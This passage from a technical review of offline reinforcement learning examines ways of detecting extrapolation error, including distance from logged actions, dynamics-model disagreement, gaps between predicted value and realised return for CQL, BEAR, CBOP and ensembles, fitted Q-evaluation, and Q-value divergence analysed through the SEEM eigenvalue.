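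In the four-actor chain, the actor that supplied the targets was closer to the data than TD3+BC's in most runs, although the deployed actor was farther out. Measuring only the deployed actor would therefore have made the chain's training look riskier than it was. Choi and colleagues also used a single TD3+BC critic to compare the value of each method's a′ with the value of the logged next action. The difference was 38% smaller for the chain at the median. This suggests that the chain's targets relied less on extrapolation, but the critic may be wrong, and the researchers do not claim that either method learned more accurate values.

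Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also change how the algorithm picks a′. Their method, TD3PA, shifts a′ towards nearby actions that still have a high value after a penalty for disagreement between the two critics. They reused the squared-distance measurement to compare TD3PA with TD3+BC, CQL and a random policy on HalfCheetah and AntMaze. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. They report that TD3PA chose actions closer to the logged ones on the complex tasks, but again show this only in plots. TD3PA's scores on six AntMaze datasets total 425.6, compared with 258.8 for CQL and 163.8 for TD3+BC.

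In this comparison, returns thus improved as actions moved closer to the data, while An and colleagues found that agents that ranged more widely had better returns. Researchers therefore can't tell from distance alone which actions outside the data are worth taking. *Beyond Penalization* sorts these actions into beneficial and detrimental ones.

### Disagreement among dynamics models

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Several models trained on the same log from different random starting weights should agree where the log has many examples, since each has to fit the same transitions. Elsewhere nothing forces them to agree. *MOPO* (2020) describes a penalty based on this idea. If μᵢ is the average next state that model i predicts and μ̄ is the mean of these predictions over all N models, the disagreement is

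u(s, a) = max over i of ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)‖.

If three models predict speeds of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.8, their mean is 1.3 and their disagreement is 0.5, the distance from the mean to the farthest prediction. Disagreement also depends on the units and number of state variables, so values for Hopper and Walker2d are not comparable.

Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022), in *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, measured this for TD3+BC, CQL, COMBO and IQL. They trained each algorithm on nine D4RL datasets with five seeds, and fitted seven dynamics models to each dataset. They then ran each trained agent for 50,000 steps and computed the models' median disagreement over the state-action pairs the agent visited. The table shows these medians averaged over the seeds, next to the median for the logged data.

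| Dataset | Logged data | TD3+BC | CQL | COMBO | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 10.09 | 7.96 | 8.11 | 10.25 | 7.96 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 23.96 | 15.78 | 17.51 | 21.54 | 16.82 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 11.03 | 10.74 | 9.17 | 23.30 | 8.50 |
| Hopper medium | 2.19 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.07 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 5.13 | 4.48 | 3.76 | 3.90 | 3.59 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
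| Walker2d medium | 14.01 | 9.14 | 8.08 | 8.81 | 10.73 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 27.59 | 14.21 | 13.03 | 14.80 | 16.09 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 12.87 | 8.86 | 8.17 | 75.93 | 9.74 |

On all nine datasets, the seven models disagreed less about the actions chosen by TD3+BC, CQL and IQL than about the logged actions. This is surprising because the models were trained on the logged data, which should make their disagreement there unusually low. Fu, Wu and Boulet took the low disagreement for IQL as a sign that it was too cautious and designed a relaxed variant. For COMBO, which trains partly on transitions from a learned simulator, disagreement was higher than for the logged actions on HalfCheetah medium and all three medium-expert datasets.

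Fu, Wu and Boulet conclude that out-of-support actions are a "double-edged sword", sometimes helping an agent and sometimes exposing it to extrapolation error. Their table has stronger evidence of the harm than of the benefit. COMBO had the lowest average return of the four agents on the three medium-expert datasets. It had the highest on HalfCheetah medium, with a score of 54.6, but its disagreement was only 0.16 above the data's and varied by 0.71 across seeds. On Hopper medium, COMBO scored 92.2 and the next best agent, IQL, scored 64.6. But COMBO's disagreement on that dataset was below the data's and the lowest of the four, so the measurement is no evidence that its advantage came from riskier actions.

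The value of 75.93 on Walker2d medium-expert is also misleading as a description of COMBO in general, because one of the five runs crashed with exploding Q-values. The standard deviation across seeds was 149.39, which is what four runs near 9 and one near 343 would produce. COMBO's score on that dataset, 85.0 with a standard deviation of 42.6, also fits four good runs and one failure.

### What the median and the disagreement leave out

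Taking the median within each run loses even more information. If 60% of an agent's steps have a disagreement of 8 and the other 40% have 100, the median is 8, the same as for an agent that always stays close to the data. As with log-densities, a more extreme percentile or the share of steps past a cutoff would distinguish the two agents.

The values in the table also combine the effects of unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states. Fu, Wu and Boulet computed disagreement at the states each agent visited, so an agent that ends up in an unfamiliar posture can show high disagreement even if it then does exactly what the behaviour policy would have done. To isolate the effect of the action, a researcher could compare u(s, π(s)) with u(s, a) at the same logged states. An and colleagues measured distances only at logged states, which avoids this confusion but can't detect whether an agent has reached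 states far from the data.

Models can also agree about an action that the log lacks. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) found that disagreement tracks prediction error more closely than it tracks distance from the data, and that the models' uncertainty can be very low far from the data. They tested several formulas, including the largest difference between any two models' predictions. This difference is always between u and twice u, so the results should be a fair guide to u as well.

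In one experiment, researchers trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on others from the same task. The rank correlation between the largest pairwise difference in the models' predictions and the true prediction error was 0.79 on HalfCheetah and 0.77 on Hopper, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. In another, they trained policies inside the learned models without any penalty, kept those whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The correlation fell to 0.58 on HalfCheetah but only to 0.75 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, disagreement was therefore less reliable for policies that exploit the models' errors, which are the ones researchers most need to detect.

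How the models are built also affects how much they disagree. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of a learned dynamics model for a four-legged robot, treats it as established that models sharing most of their layers show too little disagreement. Critics can have a similar problem. An and colleagues show that if all the critics' estimates agree at a logged action and change in nearly the same way as the action moves in some direction, they will also agree at unlogged actions a short way in that direction. On Hopper medium, SAC-N's returns were much worse when its critics were aligned like this.

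## Comparing predicted value with realised return

Researchers use the value gap to test directly whether the critic valued an action correctly. The action's distance from the data and the disagreement among dynamics models don't measure this.

### The value gap and how to compute it

For a policy π with critic Q̂, the value gap is

gap = E[Q̂(s₀, a₀)] − E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ],

where s₀ is a start state, a₀ is the agent's action there, and rₜ is the reward t steps later in a real run from s₀. Measuring it takes five steps:

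1. Choose a set of start states.
2. Compute the agent's action in each state and average the critic's Q-values for these actions.
3. Run the agent from the same states.
4. Multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with the γ used in training, and add up each run.
5. Subtract the average discounted return from the average prediction.

The fourth step is easy to forget because benchmark scores use undiscounted returns. If a task gives a reward of 3 per step for 1,000 steps, the undiscounted return is 3,000, but the return at a discount of 0.99 is 3 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99), or about 300. A critic that predicts 320 overestimates the discounted return by about 20, even though 320 looks far too low next to the episode score of 3,000.

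Errors can also cancel in the average. If the critic predicts 360 in one start state and 240 in another, and the agent earns 300 from both, the errors are +60 and −60 and the average gap is zero. Reporting the average size of the errors, here 60, or plotting their distribution shows these errors. A real gap can also be hard to detect with few runs. If the errors have a standard deviation of 60 across start states, ten runs give a standard error of about 19, so a gap of 20 would be hard to tell from zero.

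### Choices that change the answer

Researchers can compare predicted values with returns from logged states or from the initial states of episodes. Using logged states tests the critic where it had training data, while using initial states tests its predictions of the return of a whole episode. The average true value can differ between the two groups. For example, a state in which a robot is already running usually has a higher value than one in which it is standing still. Suppose the average true value is 300 for logged states and 280 for initial states. A researcher who averages predictions over logged states but runs the agent from initial states will find that predictions exceed returns by 20, even if the critic is perfect. Running the agent from the logged states avoids this error but requires a simulator that can be reset to them.

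Time limits can create a similar false gap. Simulators often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, while many implementations train the critic as though the task continued. At step 900 of the example, such a critic should predict about 300, but the agent can collect only 100 more rewards, with a discounted total of 190. The gap is +110 even though the critic has learned what it was trained to predict. Restarting the step count at each start state removes this gap if the run is long enough. At a discount of 0.99, about 460 steps capture 99% of the value of a constant reward. At 0.998, which Alles and colleagues use for some mazes, about 2,300 steps are needed.

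SAC and many algorithms built on it give the agent an entropy bonus for acting unpredictably. If the training targets include this bonus, the Q-values do too. At a discount of 0.99, a bonus averaging 0.1 per step adds about 10 to the prediction but nothing to the task's return. The bonus can be negative when the policy's actions are tightly concentrated, which can make the critic look too pessimistic. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) leaves the bonus out of all but the last step of its training targets, partly because the bonus inflates the scale of the Q-values. A researcher comparing predictions with returns for an agent trained with the bonus should add it to the realised rewards or remove it from the predictions.

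When an agent has several critics, the gap between predicted value and realised return depends on how the researcher combines their predictions. If three critics predict 310, 320 and 345 and the agent earns 300, the gap is +10 for the minimum and +25 for the mean. The minimum is the relevant estimate if the algorithm trains on it, but individual critics can still be inaccurate when its gap is small.

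The prediction must also be for the policy that runs at test time. BEAR, for example, samples several actions from its actor and executes the one with the highest Q-value, which Kumar and colleagues (2019) found worked better than following the actor directly. Averaging the Q-values of all the samples would instead estimate the value of following the actor directly, and would give a lower prediction.

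### Measured gaps for CQL, BEAR and ensembles

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues measured the gap between predicted value and realised return on three Hopper datasets to check whether CQL's estimates stay below the true values. One of the datasets, "Hopper-mixed", is now called medium-replay. They compared CQL with BEAR, with ensembles that take the minimum of 2 to 20 critics' estimates, and with a variant of CQL that lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions without raising those of logged actions.

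| Method | Hopper-medium-expert | Hopper-mixed | Hopper-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43.20 | −10.93 | −7.48 |
| CQL variant | −151.36 | −22.87 | −156.70 |
| Minimum of 2 critics | 3.71 million | 15.00 million | 26.03 trillion |
| Minimum of 4 critics | 2.93 million | 59,930 | 437.57 million |
| Minimum of 10 critics | 320,000 | 8,920 | 1.12 trillion |
| Minimum of 20 critics | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
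| BEAR | 65.93 | 1,399.46 | 4.32 |

CQL and its variant were the only methods with negative gaps on all three datasets. The ensembles' gaps are far too large to come from discounting or time limits. At a discount of 0.99, a value of 3.71 million would require an average reward of about 37,000 per step, whereas a good Hopper agent earns about 3, as in the worked example. Twenty critics did better than two but were still far from adequate, which fits the later finding that SAC-N sometimes needs hundreds. BEAR's estimates were close to its returns on Hopper-medium but impossibly high on Hopper-mixed.

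CQL underestimates by design. For a small environment and without sampling error, the paper proves that

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · E[Σₜ γᵗ D(sₜ)], where D(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

V is the policy's true value, V̂ is the critic's average estimate over the policy's actions, α is the weight of the penalty, and D measures how far the policy departs from the behaviour policy. D is 1 if the agent always picks an action that the behaviour policy picks half the time, and 9 if the behaviour policy picks that action one time in ten. With α at 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the critic would underestimate the policy's value by at least 10 in the first case and 90 in the second. A large negative gap can therefore mean that the agent has departed further from common behaviour, even though all its actions are within the behaviour policy's support.

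This guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions. The variant's guarantee is stronger because it covers individual actions, but the variant underestimates the policy's value more. In the table, its underestimates are 2 to 21 times as large as CQL's.

Kumar and colleagues averaged the predictions over logged states but described the return only as the policy's actual discounted return, so the runs used to measure it may have started from other states. They also reported one value per method and dataset, with no spread across seeds. These limitations could matter for a gap of 4 or −7, but not for one in the millions.

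A smaller gap between predicted value and realised return doesn't always come with a higher score. On Hopper-medium, BEAR's gap was closer to zero than CQL's, yet BEAR scored lower (47.6 against 58.0). BEAR's gap was 21 times as large on Hopper-mixed as on Hopper-medium-expert, yet it scored higher on Hopper-mixed (25.3 against 4.0). The BEAR scores come from the D4RL release, so they may be from different training runs than the gaps.

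Kumar and colleagues had already plotted Q-values minus realised returns for BEAR and BCQ in 2019. Both learned from a million transitions generated by partly trained policies, for Walker2d and Ant, a four-legged robot. On Walker2d, BCQ's difference tended to diverge downwards, while BEAR's was steadier. On Ant, the two were similar, with BEAR's slightly lower. The results appear only as plots and cover data of one quality, so they do not contradict BEAR's much larger error on Hopper-mixed. BCQ's result on Walker2d shows that a negative difference can come from unstable training as well as deliberate pessimism.

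### Where gaps and scores come apart

*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CBOP, which uses learned dynamics models to predict up to ten steps ahead. It combines value estimates from different horizons, giving more weight to those with less uncertainty, and trains on a value ψ standard deviations below the combined estimate.

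Jeong and colleagues measured the gap between predicted value and realised return for CBOP and CQL by sampling logged states and running each agent from them until the episode ended. The CQL scores in the table below come from the 2020 CQL paper because the CBOP paper appears to swap CQL's Hopper and Walker2d scores on the medium and medium-expert datasets.

| Dataset | CQL gap | CBOP gap | CQL score | CBOP score |
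|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | −61.84 | −55.83 | 58.0 | 102.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | −142.89 | −172.45 | 48.6 | 104.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | −79.67 | −114.39 | 111.0 | 111.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium | −222.43 | −106.24 | 44.4 | 74.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | −363.00 | −84.42 | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | −310.95 | −210.51 | 62.4 | 105.4 |
| Walker2d medium | −167.36 | −84.70 | 79.2 | 95.5 |
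| Walker2d medium-replay | −285.02 | −80.31 | 26.7 | 92.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | −156.71 | −75.89 | 98.7 | 117.2 |

The main text of the CBOP paper has a shorter table with only the Hopper results. The table labels its first two rows medium-replay, but the surrounding text and the appendix show that the first row is medium. Positive and negative errors cancelling out can't explain the averages, because even the highest error in each sample was negative.

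Jeong and colleagues point out that CBOP underestimated more than CQL on Hopper medium-replay and medium-expert but performed much better. With the corrected scores, CBOP and CQL are practically tied on medium-expert, so only medium-replay supports the claim. The size of CBOP's advantage there is uncertain, because Kim and Oh got a score of 88.7 when they ran CQL on that dataset themselves, compared with the 48.6 in the table. On the other seven datasets, CBOP underestimated less and scored higher. The medium-replay result is a counterexample to the idea that the better agent always has the smaller gap, but it is not evidence that gap size and performance are generally unrelated.

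The CQL gaps also differ greatly between the two papers. Jeong and colleagues' underestimates are about 8 times as large as the 2020 paper's on Hopper medium, 13 times as large on medium-replay and nearly twice as large on medium-expert. They used a later version of the datasets, and differences in start states or penalty weights could also have contributed. Comparing gaps across papers is unreliable even when the algorithm and dataset have the same names.

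Some pessimism was still essential to CBOP's results. When Jeong and colleagues trained on the combined estimate without subtracting anything, the agent failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of 18 datasets.

Alles and colleagues looked for overestimation on four Walker2d datasets, with three seeds per agent. They compared C-LAP with two altered versions, one without the limit on the policy's latent actions and one without latent actions at all. Both altered versions got poor returns and estimated values above a reference taken from the dataset. C-LAP achieved high returns, and its estimates stayed close to the reference except on medium-replay, where its returns also exceeded those of the logged behaviour.

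By contrast, MOPO had low value estimates, as did MOBILE, a similar algorithm that penalises disagreement among value estimates. PLAS's estimates were stable on the expert dataset but collapsed on the other three. Alles and colleagues concluded that overestimation did not seem to be causing these methods' weak results. PLAS still scored 79.4 on the medium dataset and 109.4 on medium-expert in the paper's benchmark.

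However, the reference values were the dataset's average return and average maximum value, not what each agent earned. An agent with estimates below the reference can still overestimate its own return. If the reference is 300 and an agent predicts 150 but earns 50, it looks cautious even though it overestimates its return by 100. This could have happened with MOBILE, which scored only 15.0 on the expert dataset. Computing each agent's value gap, its predicted value minus its realised return, would show whether it did.

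### Excessive pessimism

Lowering every Q-value by the same amount may not reduce the return, because the actions keep the same order. Uneven pessimism can lower the return by ranking a good action below a worse one, and the average gap between predicted value and realised return cannot show whether this has happened.

The underestimates can be large. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, CQL's score of 46.2 corresponds to an undiscounted return of about 5,450. If the rewards arrive evenly over 1,000 steps, the discounted return is about 545. A gap of −363 would mean that the critic predicted only a third of the agent's actual discounted return. This is a rough estimate, since the score and the gap come from different papers.

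Kim and Oh try to reduce this pessimism with CPQL, which adds several steps of logged rewards to CQL's training targets. In simplified form, the target at step i of a logged trajectory is

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ[(1 − λ) Q(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + λ yᵢ₊₁].

Here λ sets how much weight the target gives to the logged continuation instead of the action the policy would choose. In the earlier example, the critic valued an unlogged action at 15, while the best logged action was worth 10. With a reward of 1, λ at 0.5 and a logged continuation worth 10, the target is 13.38 instead of 15.85. The overestimate affects the target less, so a smaller pessimism penalty can be enough.

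CPQL averaged 83.5 and CQL 67.3 across 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, with five seeds each. On Walker2d, CPQL's returns also depended less on the penalty weight α than CQL's did. These results suggest that reducing pessimism helped, but multi-step targets may also improve learning in other ways, and comparing returns doesn't distinguish the two effects.

CPQL also makes the gap harder to measure, because in theory its critic converges to the value of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. If the mixture is worth 250 and the learned policy alone is worth 300, an exact critic predicts 250, so the gap is −50 when the researcher runs only the learned policy and zero when the researcher runs the mixture.

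Pessimism can do more harm if training continues online. Kim and Oh trained agents offline with CQL and then switched to SAC. Agents trained with a larger α lost more performance at the start of online training.

### Estimating returns without running the agent

When researchers can't run every candidate agent, the simplest alternative is to rank them by their own critics' predictions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, trains agents with many settings on historical data. It scores each agent by its average critic value at the end of training, then compares these scores with actual returns.

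Choosing the agent with the highest predicted value favours agents that overestimate, just as choosing the action with the highest Q-value favours actions whose values are overestimated. On all three Hopper datasets in the 2020 CQL comparison, this rule would pick the method that takes the minimum of two critics' Q-values. SAC, which uses that minimum, scored 1.6 on Hopper-medium-expert, 3.5 on Hopper-mixed and 0.8 on Hopper-medium.

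Fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE, trains a second critic to score a fixed policy. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes it as a variant of fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm for finding good policies. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the trained policy π and start a new critic with random weights.
2. For each logged transition, compute the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) with the new critic's latest estimates.
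3. Fit the critic to these targets.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for a set number of rounds.
5. Average the critic's values for the policy's actions at the initial states in the log.

FQE removes one source of overestimation, because the policy was trained to choose actions that the first critic valued highly and was not trained against the second critic. However, the second critic has the same coverage problem, because it must still estimate the value of π(s′), which may not be in the log. In the earlier example, the unlogged action's true value is 2, but the second critic might estimate it at 7 or −3. It could also repeat the first critic's estimate of 15 if both networks generalise in the same way. The problem disappears when FQE evaluates the behaviour policy itself, because the log then contains the next action.

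In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Paine and colleagues studied how to choose among agents trained with different settings. According to Jeong and colleagues, Paine's team found that an FQE critic guided this choice better than the critic from training. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the study tested only imitation and two critic-based methods, which newer algorithms have outperformed.

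Jeong and colleagues tested FQE on CBOP agents trained with four values of ψ on six HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets. FQE picked the best value on four of the six. On HalfCheetah medium, the agent it picked scored 72.4, only slightly below the best agent's 74.3. On the Walker2d full-replay dataset, which contains everything the data-collecting agent experienced in training, the agent it picked scored 89.3 and the best scored 107.8, both far above the logged behaviour's 39.8.

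The rank correlation between FQE's ordering and the true ordering was 0.8 or 1.0 on all six datasets. With four candidates, 0.8 means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. A random ordering would do at least this well one time in six, so reaching this level on every dataset is much stronger evidence than any single result. But all the candidates came from one pessimistic algorithm, and the test didn't include Hopper. FQE might do worse on a mixture of good agents and agents that choose many out-of-support actions.

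Researchers must also choose settings for FQE itself. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) considers 24 FQE configurations and selects four different ones across six environments. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that FQE still requires online tuning for these settings. It proposes TOReL, which tunes agents without online data, and tests it on IQL, MOPO and two other algorithms. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) also address how to choose an evaluator.

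Importance sampling avoids bootstrapping by reweighting logged returns. In its simplest form, it multiplies each episode's return by the product of π(a|s)/β(a|s) over all its steps. If this ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the weight is about 21,000, so a few episodes can dominate the result. Reweighting cannot recover the outcome of an action that the behaviour policy never took. Newer methods estimate how often the agent would visit each state relative to the behaviour policy, which usually reduces the variance but adds bias. Kumar and colleagues note that out-of-support actions can affect these methods too, because they rely on dynamic programming.

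Another shortcut is to compare the critic's predictions with returns already in the log. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) does this at initial states, evaluating each training run at the step with the lowest squared error. The comparison revealed severe overestimation by the algorithm NFQ. But the behaviour policy earned the logged return, so the test can penalise an agent for improving on that policy and can also miss overestimation. If the log averages 200, a better agent that correctly predicts 300 has an apparent error of 100, while an agent that predicts 200 but would earn only 150 has none.

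If researchers can do a few real runs, they can combine the results with offline estimates. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes one protocol that first calibrates offline evaluators on policies of known quality. Another protocol uses a bandit algorithm to choose which trained agent to run next, based on the returns observed so far.

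## Reading Q-value curves during training

Measuring a value gap requires running the agent, and estimating one offline requires a second critic that may also be wrong. Plotting a Q-value curve requires neither, because training already computes Q-values at every update and researchers only need to plot their average against the number of training steps. A curve that climbs without limit is clear evidence that the critic has failed, but a flat curve is much weaker evidence that it has succeeded.

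### What to plot, and the simplest alarm

Researchers usually average Q-values over states in the log. They can average Q(s, a) for the logged actions or Q(s, π(s)) for the actions the agent would choose now. Plotting both is useful because training pulls the estimates for logged actions towards targets but may never correct the estimates for other actions. In the earlier example, the critic's values for the two logged actions average 9, and its value for the agent's choice is 15. If the two curves move apart, the agent is shifting towards actions that the critic rates above the logged ones. Researchers can't tell from the curves whether those actions are really better.

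Diverging values can grow by many powers of ten, so a log scale is often necessary. But a log scale can't show negative numbers, which makes it unsuitable for a critic whose values diverge downwards. A single failed run can dominate an average across seeds, as it did for COMBO's disagreement on Walker2d, so plotting a separate line for each seed is better.

The simplest alarm is a Q-value larger than any return the task allows. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, then

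|Q(s, a)| ≤ R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max / (1 − γ).

With rewards of up to 3 and a discount of 0.99, the ceiling is 300. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TD3PA, prove that their method's Q-values stay within this limit if they start between −R_max and R_max and every update is exact, because the largest possible target is then 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300. A critic with a separate entry for every state-action pair could overestimate badly, but it could never cross the ceiling from below. A neural network can cross it because changing one estimate also changes others.

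The formula's upper bound on returns is often too high. If a maze gives a reward of 1 at the goal and the episode then ends, no return can exceed 1, but the formula gives 100. For SAC, the bound also has to allow for the entropy bonus.

A critic's estimates can stay well below the ceiling on returns and still be wrong. If they settle at 280 but the agent earns 150, the critic overestimates by 130, and the flat curve gives no sign of it. Something similar happened on HalfCheetah medium, where Zhang and colleagues found a final error of 133 for TD3+BC. The agent's score of 48.3 corresponds to a discounted return of roughly 570, and the ceiling is at least 1,200, since an expert earns about 12 per step. Only a comparison with real returns can detect stable overestimation like this, whereas divergence is visible from the curve alone because the values never settle.

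### Two agents trained on the same data

In the paper that introduced BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG agents on Hopper in three settings, without letting them act in the environment. They plotted each agent's value estimates beside an estimate of its true value calculated from real runs.

| Setting | Source of the data | Offline agent's value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything a DDPG agent experienced in a million steps, with strong noise (0.5) added to its actions | Highly unstable |
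| Concurrent | Another DDPG agent, learning at the same time from the same buffer, with weaker noise (0.1) | Divergent |
| Imitation | A million transitions from a trained DDPG agent | Rapidly divergent |

In all three settings, the offline agent performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The imitation result is the least surprising, because expert data are hard to learn from and the offline agent soon learned to take actions the expert would not. The final-buffer result is more troubling, because the value estimates were unstable even though the strong noise was meant to cover a wide range of states and actions.

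The concurrent setting gives the best evidence about the cause. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from identical data. The agent that collected the data had highly stable value estimates, while the other agent's estimates diverged and it performed worse in every trial. Neither poor data nor an inability of DDPG to learn Hopper can explain this result, since the collecting agent learned the task from the same transitions.

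The collecting agent could try the actions it overvalued and gather data that corrected its mistakes, but the other agent got such corrections only when the collector happened to make similar mistakes. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two agents' initial policies was enough to cause serious extrapolation error. The buffer kept growing during this experiment, so it was not strictly a fixed log, but the experiment still isolates the effect of an agent being unable to try its own actions better than a comparison between different datasets could.

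### Expert data and Atari games

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on expert data from HalfCheetah. The agent's returns were negative, but its Q-values were so large that the researchers plotted their logarithm, and enlarging the dataset did not fix the problem. Here the Q-value curve and the gap between Q-values and returns both show that the critic has failed, even without a precise ceiling on the true values.

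Value curves are also informative for discrete actions. In the Atari benchmark that introduced discrete BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues plotted the value estimates of five algorithms on nine games. Each estimate was averaged over 5,000 batches of 32 transitions. The algorithms with the best scores also had stable value estimates, and drops in performance coincided with diverging estimates.

One of the five, KL-Control, penalises departures from a fitted model of the behaviour policy. It often started well and then failed as its Q-values diverged downwards. A check for high values alone would have missed these failures. KL-Control performed well on Enduro and Seaquest, where its values did not diverge.

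The usual limits on Q-values don't apply to KL-Control either. The benchmark clips rewards to between −1 and 1, so with a discount of 0.99 an ordinary critic's values should stay between −100 and 100. But KL-Control adds the log-probability of the logged action to its training target, which is −4.6 for an action with a probability of 1%. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm failed, but its values and scores fell together, which is stronger evidence.

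### How an update can raise its own target

These curves show that values diverge but not how a network's estimates exceed a ceiling that exact updates would keep them under. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to a feedback loop they call self-excitation in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. When training raises the value of a logged state-action pair towards its target, the network also raises the value of the next state's chosen action, which raises the target. If the target rises faster than the prediction, the error grows with every update.

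To measure this, they use the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. For two state-action pairs x and x′, it is the inner product of the gradients of the two predictions with respect to the network's weights:

k(x, x′) = ⟨∇Q(x), ∇Q(x′)⟩.

A large k(x, x′) means an update at the state-action pair x strongly affects the prediction at the pair x′. If k(x, x′) is 1.2 times k(x, x), a small update that raises Q(x) by 1 raises Q(x′) by 1.2.

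Let X be all the logged state-action pairs, and let X* be the next states paired with the actions the agent would choose there. G(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values among the logged pairs, and G(X*, X) is the matrix of kernel values between the chosen and the logged pairs. Yue and colleagues define

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X).

The first term describes how far an update moves the targets, and the second how far it moves the predictions. If u is the list of differences between predictions and targets, and η is a small learning rate, one update of plain gradient descent changes it to

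u_new = (I + ηA)u,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves u unchanged. Each eigenvalue of A gives the rate at which one pattern of errors grows or shrinks. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the errors diverge. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM.

With one logged transition, A is a single number. Suppose the logged pair's similarity to itself is 1, its similarity to the next pair is 1.2, and the discount is 0.99. Then

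A = 0.99 × 1.2 − 1 = +0.188.

In the earlier example, the critic's prediction for the logged pair is 10 and the target is 15.85, a gap of 5.85. An update that raises the prediction by 1 also raises the target by 1.188, which widens the gap to 6.038. This larger gap makes the next update larger, and the values diverge.

If the similarity to the next pair is 0.9 instead, A is 0.99 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.109. The same update raises the target by only 0.891, so the gap shrinks to 5.741 and training converges. The resulting values satisfy the update but may still be wrong.

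The example also shows why staying close to the data helps. If the chosen next pair is almost identical to the logged one, both similarities are about 1 and A is −0.01, so the critic is barely stable. A lower discount also helps. With a similarity of 1.2, the critic diverges at a discount of 0.9, where A is +0.08, but not at 0.8, where A is −0.04.

### What the eigenvalue predicted

Yue and colleagues tested the rule by training critics with different discount factors. The runs with a positive SEEM were the ones whose Q-values eventually passed a million. In tests on D4RL's locomotion and AntMaze tasks, SEEM rose sharply when the Q-values began to climb rapidly.

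The researchers also predicted when a critic would collapse. They used a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane and every reward is zero, so the true value of every action is zero and any other estimate is an error. They trained a two-layer network on 100 random state-action pairs with plain gradient descent. In theory, the inverse of such a network's error falls along a straight line once training reaches a steady state. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, the predicted point of collapse. When they continued training, the network's values and weights stopped being valid numbers at that step.

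The fitted line implies an error of about 4.5 at step 450, 6.6 at step 500 and 140 at step 600. On an ordinary plot, the rise from step 450 to step 500 would look slow. An alarm set at a fixed, high value would go off only a few steps before the collapse.

Most practical agents use the Adam optimiser, which scales the update for each weight separately. With Adam, the theory predicts that the network's weights grow linearly and its Q-values grow as t^L, where t is the number of training steps and L the number of layers. Yue and colleagues trained three-layer critics on D4RL tasks, and the Q-values grew cubically, as predicted.

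Cubic growth can look harmless on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis, because the curve seems to level off. The value grows by a factor of 8 between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, but by only a third between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000. Using log scales on both axes avoids this, because cubic growth then appears as a straight line with a slope of 3.

In these experiments, the diverging agents' actions also drifted away from the data, to the edge of the permitted range. Yue and colleagues divided the size of each action by the size of an action at the boundary. The ratio was close to 1 for the agents' choices and much lower for the logged actions. This happens because a standard network without normalisation becomes almost linear far from its training data, so a small change in its weights changes its output most for extreme inputs. The extreme actions get high values,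 the actor chooses them, and their values are then used to compute the training targets.

There are reasons to be careful with SEEM. The theory assumes that the agent's choices and the direction of the kernel have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues observed this in their experiments but could not explain it. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that the assumptions behind kernel analysis normally conflict with how reinforcement learning trains networks. The paper derives an exact description of how values evolve, but only for infinitely wide networks.

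The theory also leaves out policy constraints and slowly updated target networks. Most practical algorithms compute their targets with such a network, a copy of the critic that lags behind the one being trained, and this lag weakens the feedback. Yue and colleagues removed the lag from TD3 for the SEEM experiments. In a separate comparison on reduced datasets, adding it to DDPG helped prevent divergence and improved returns.

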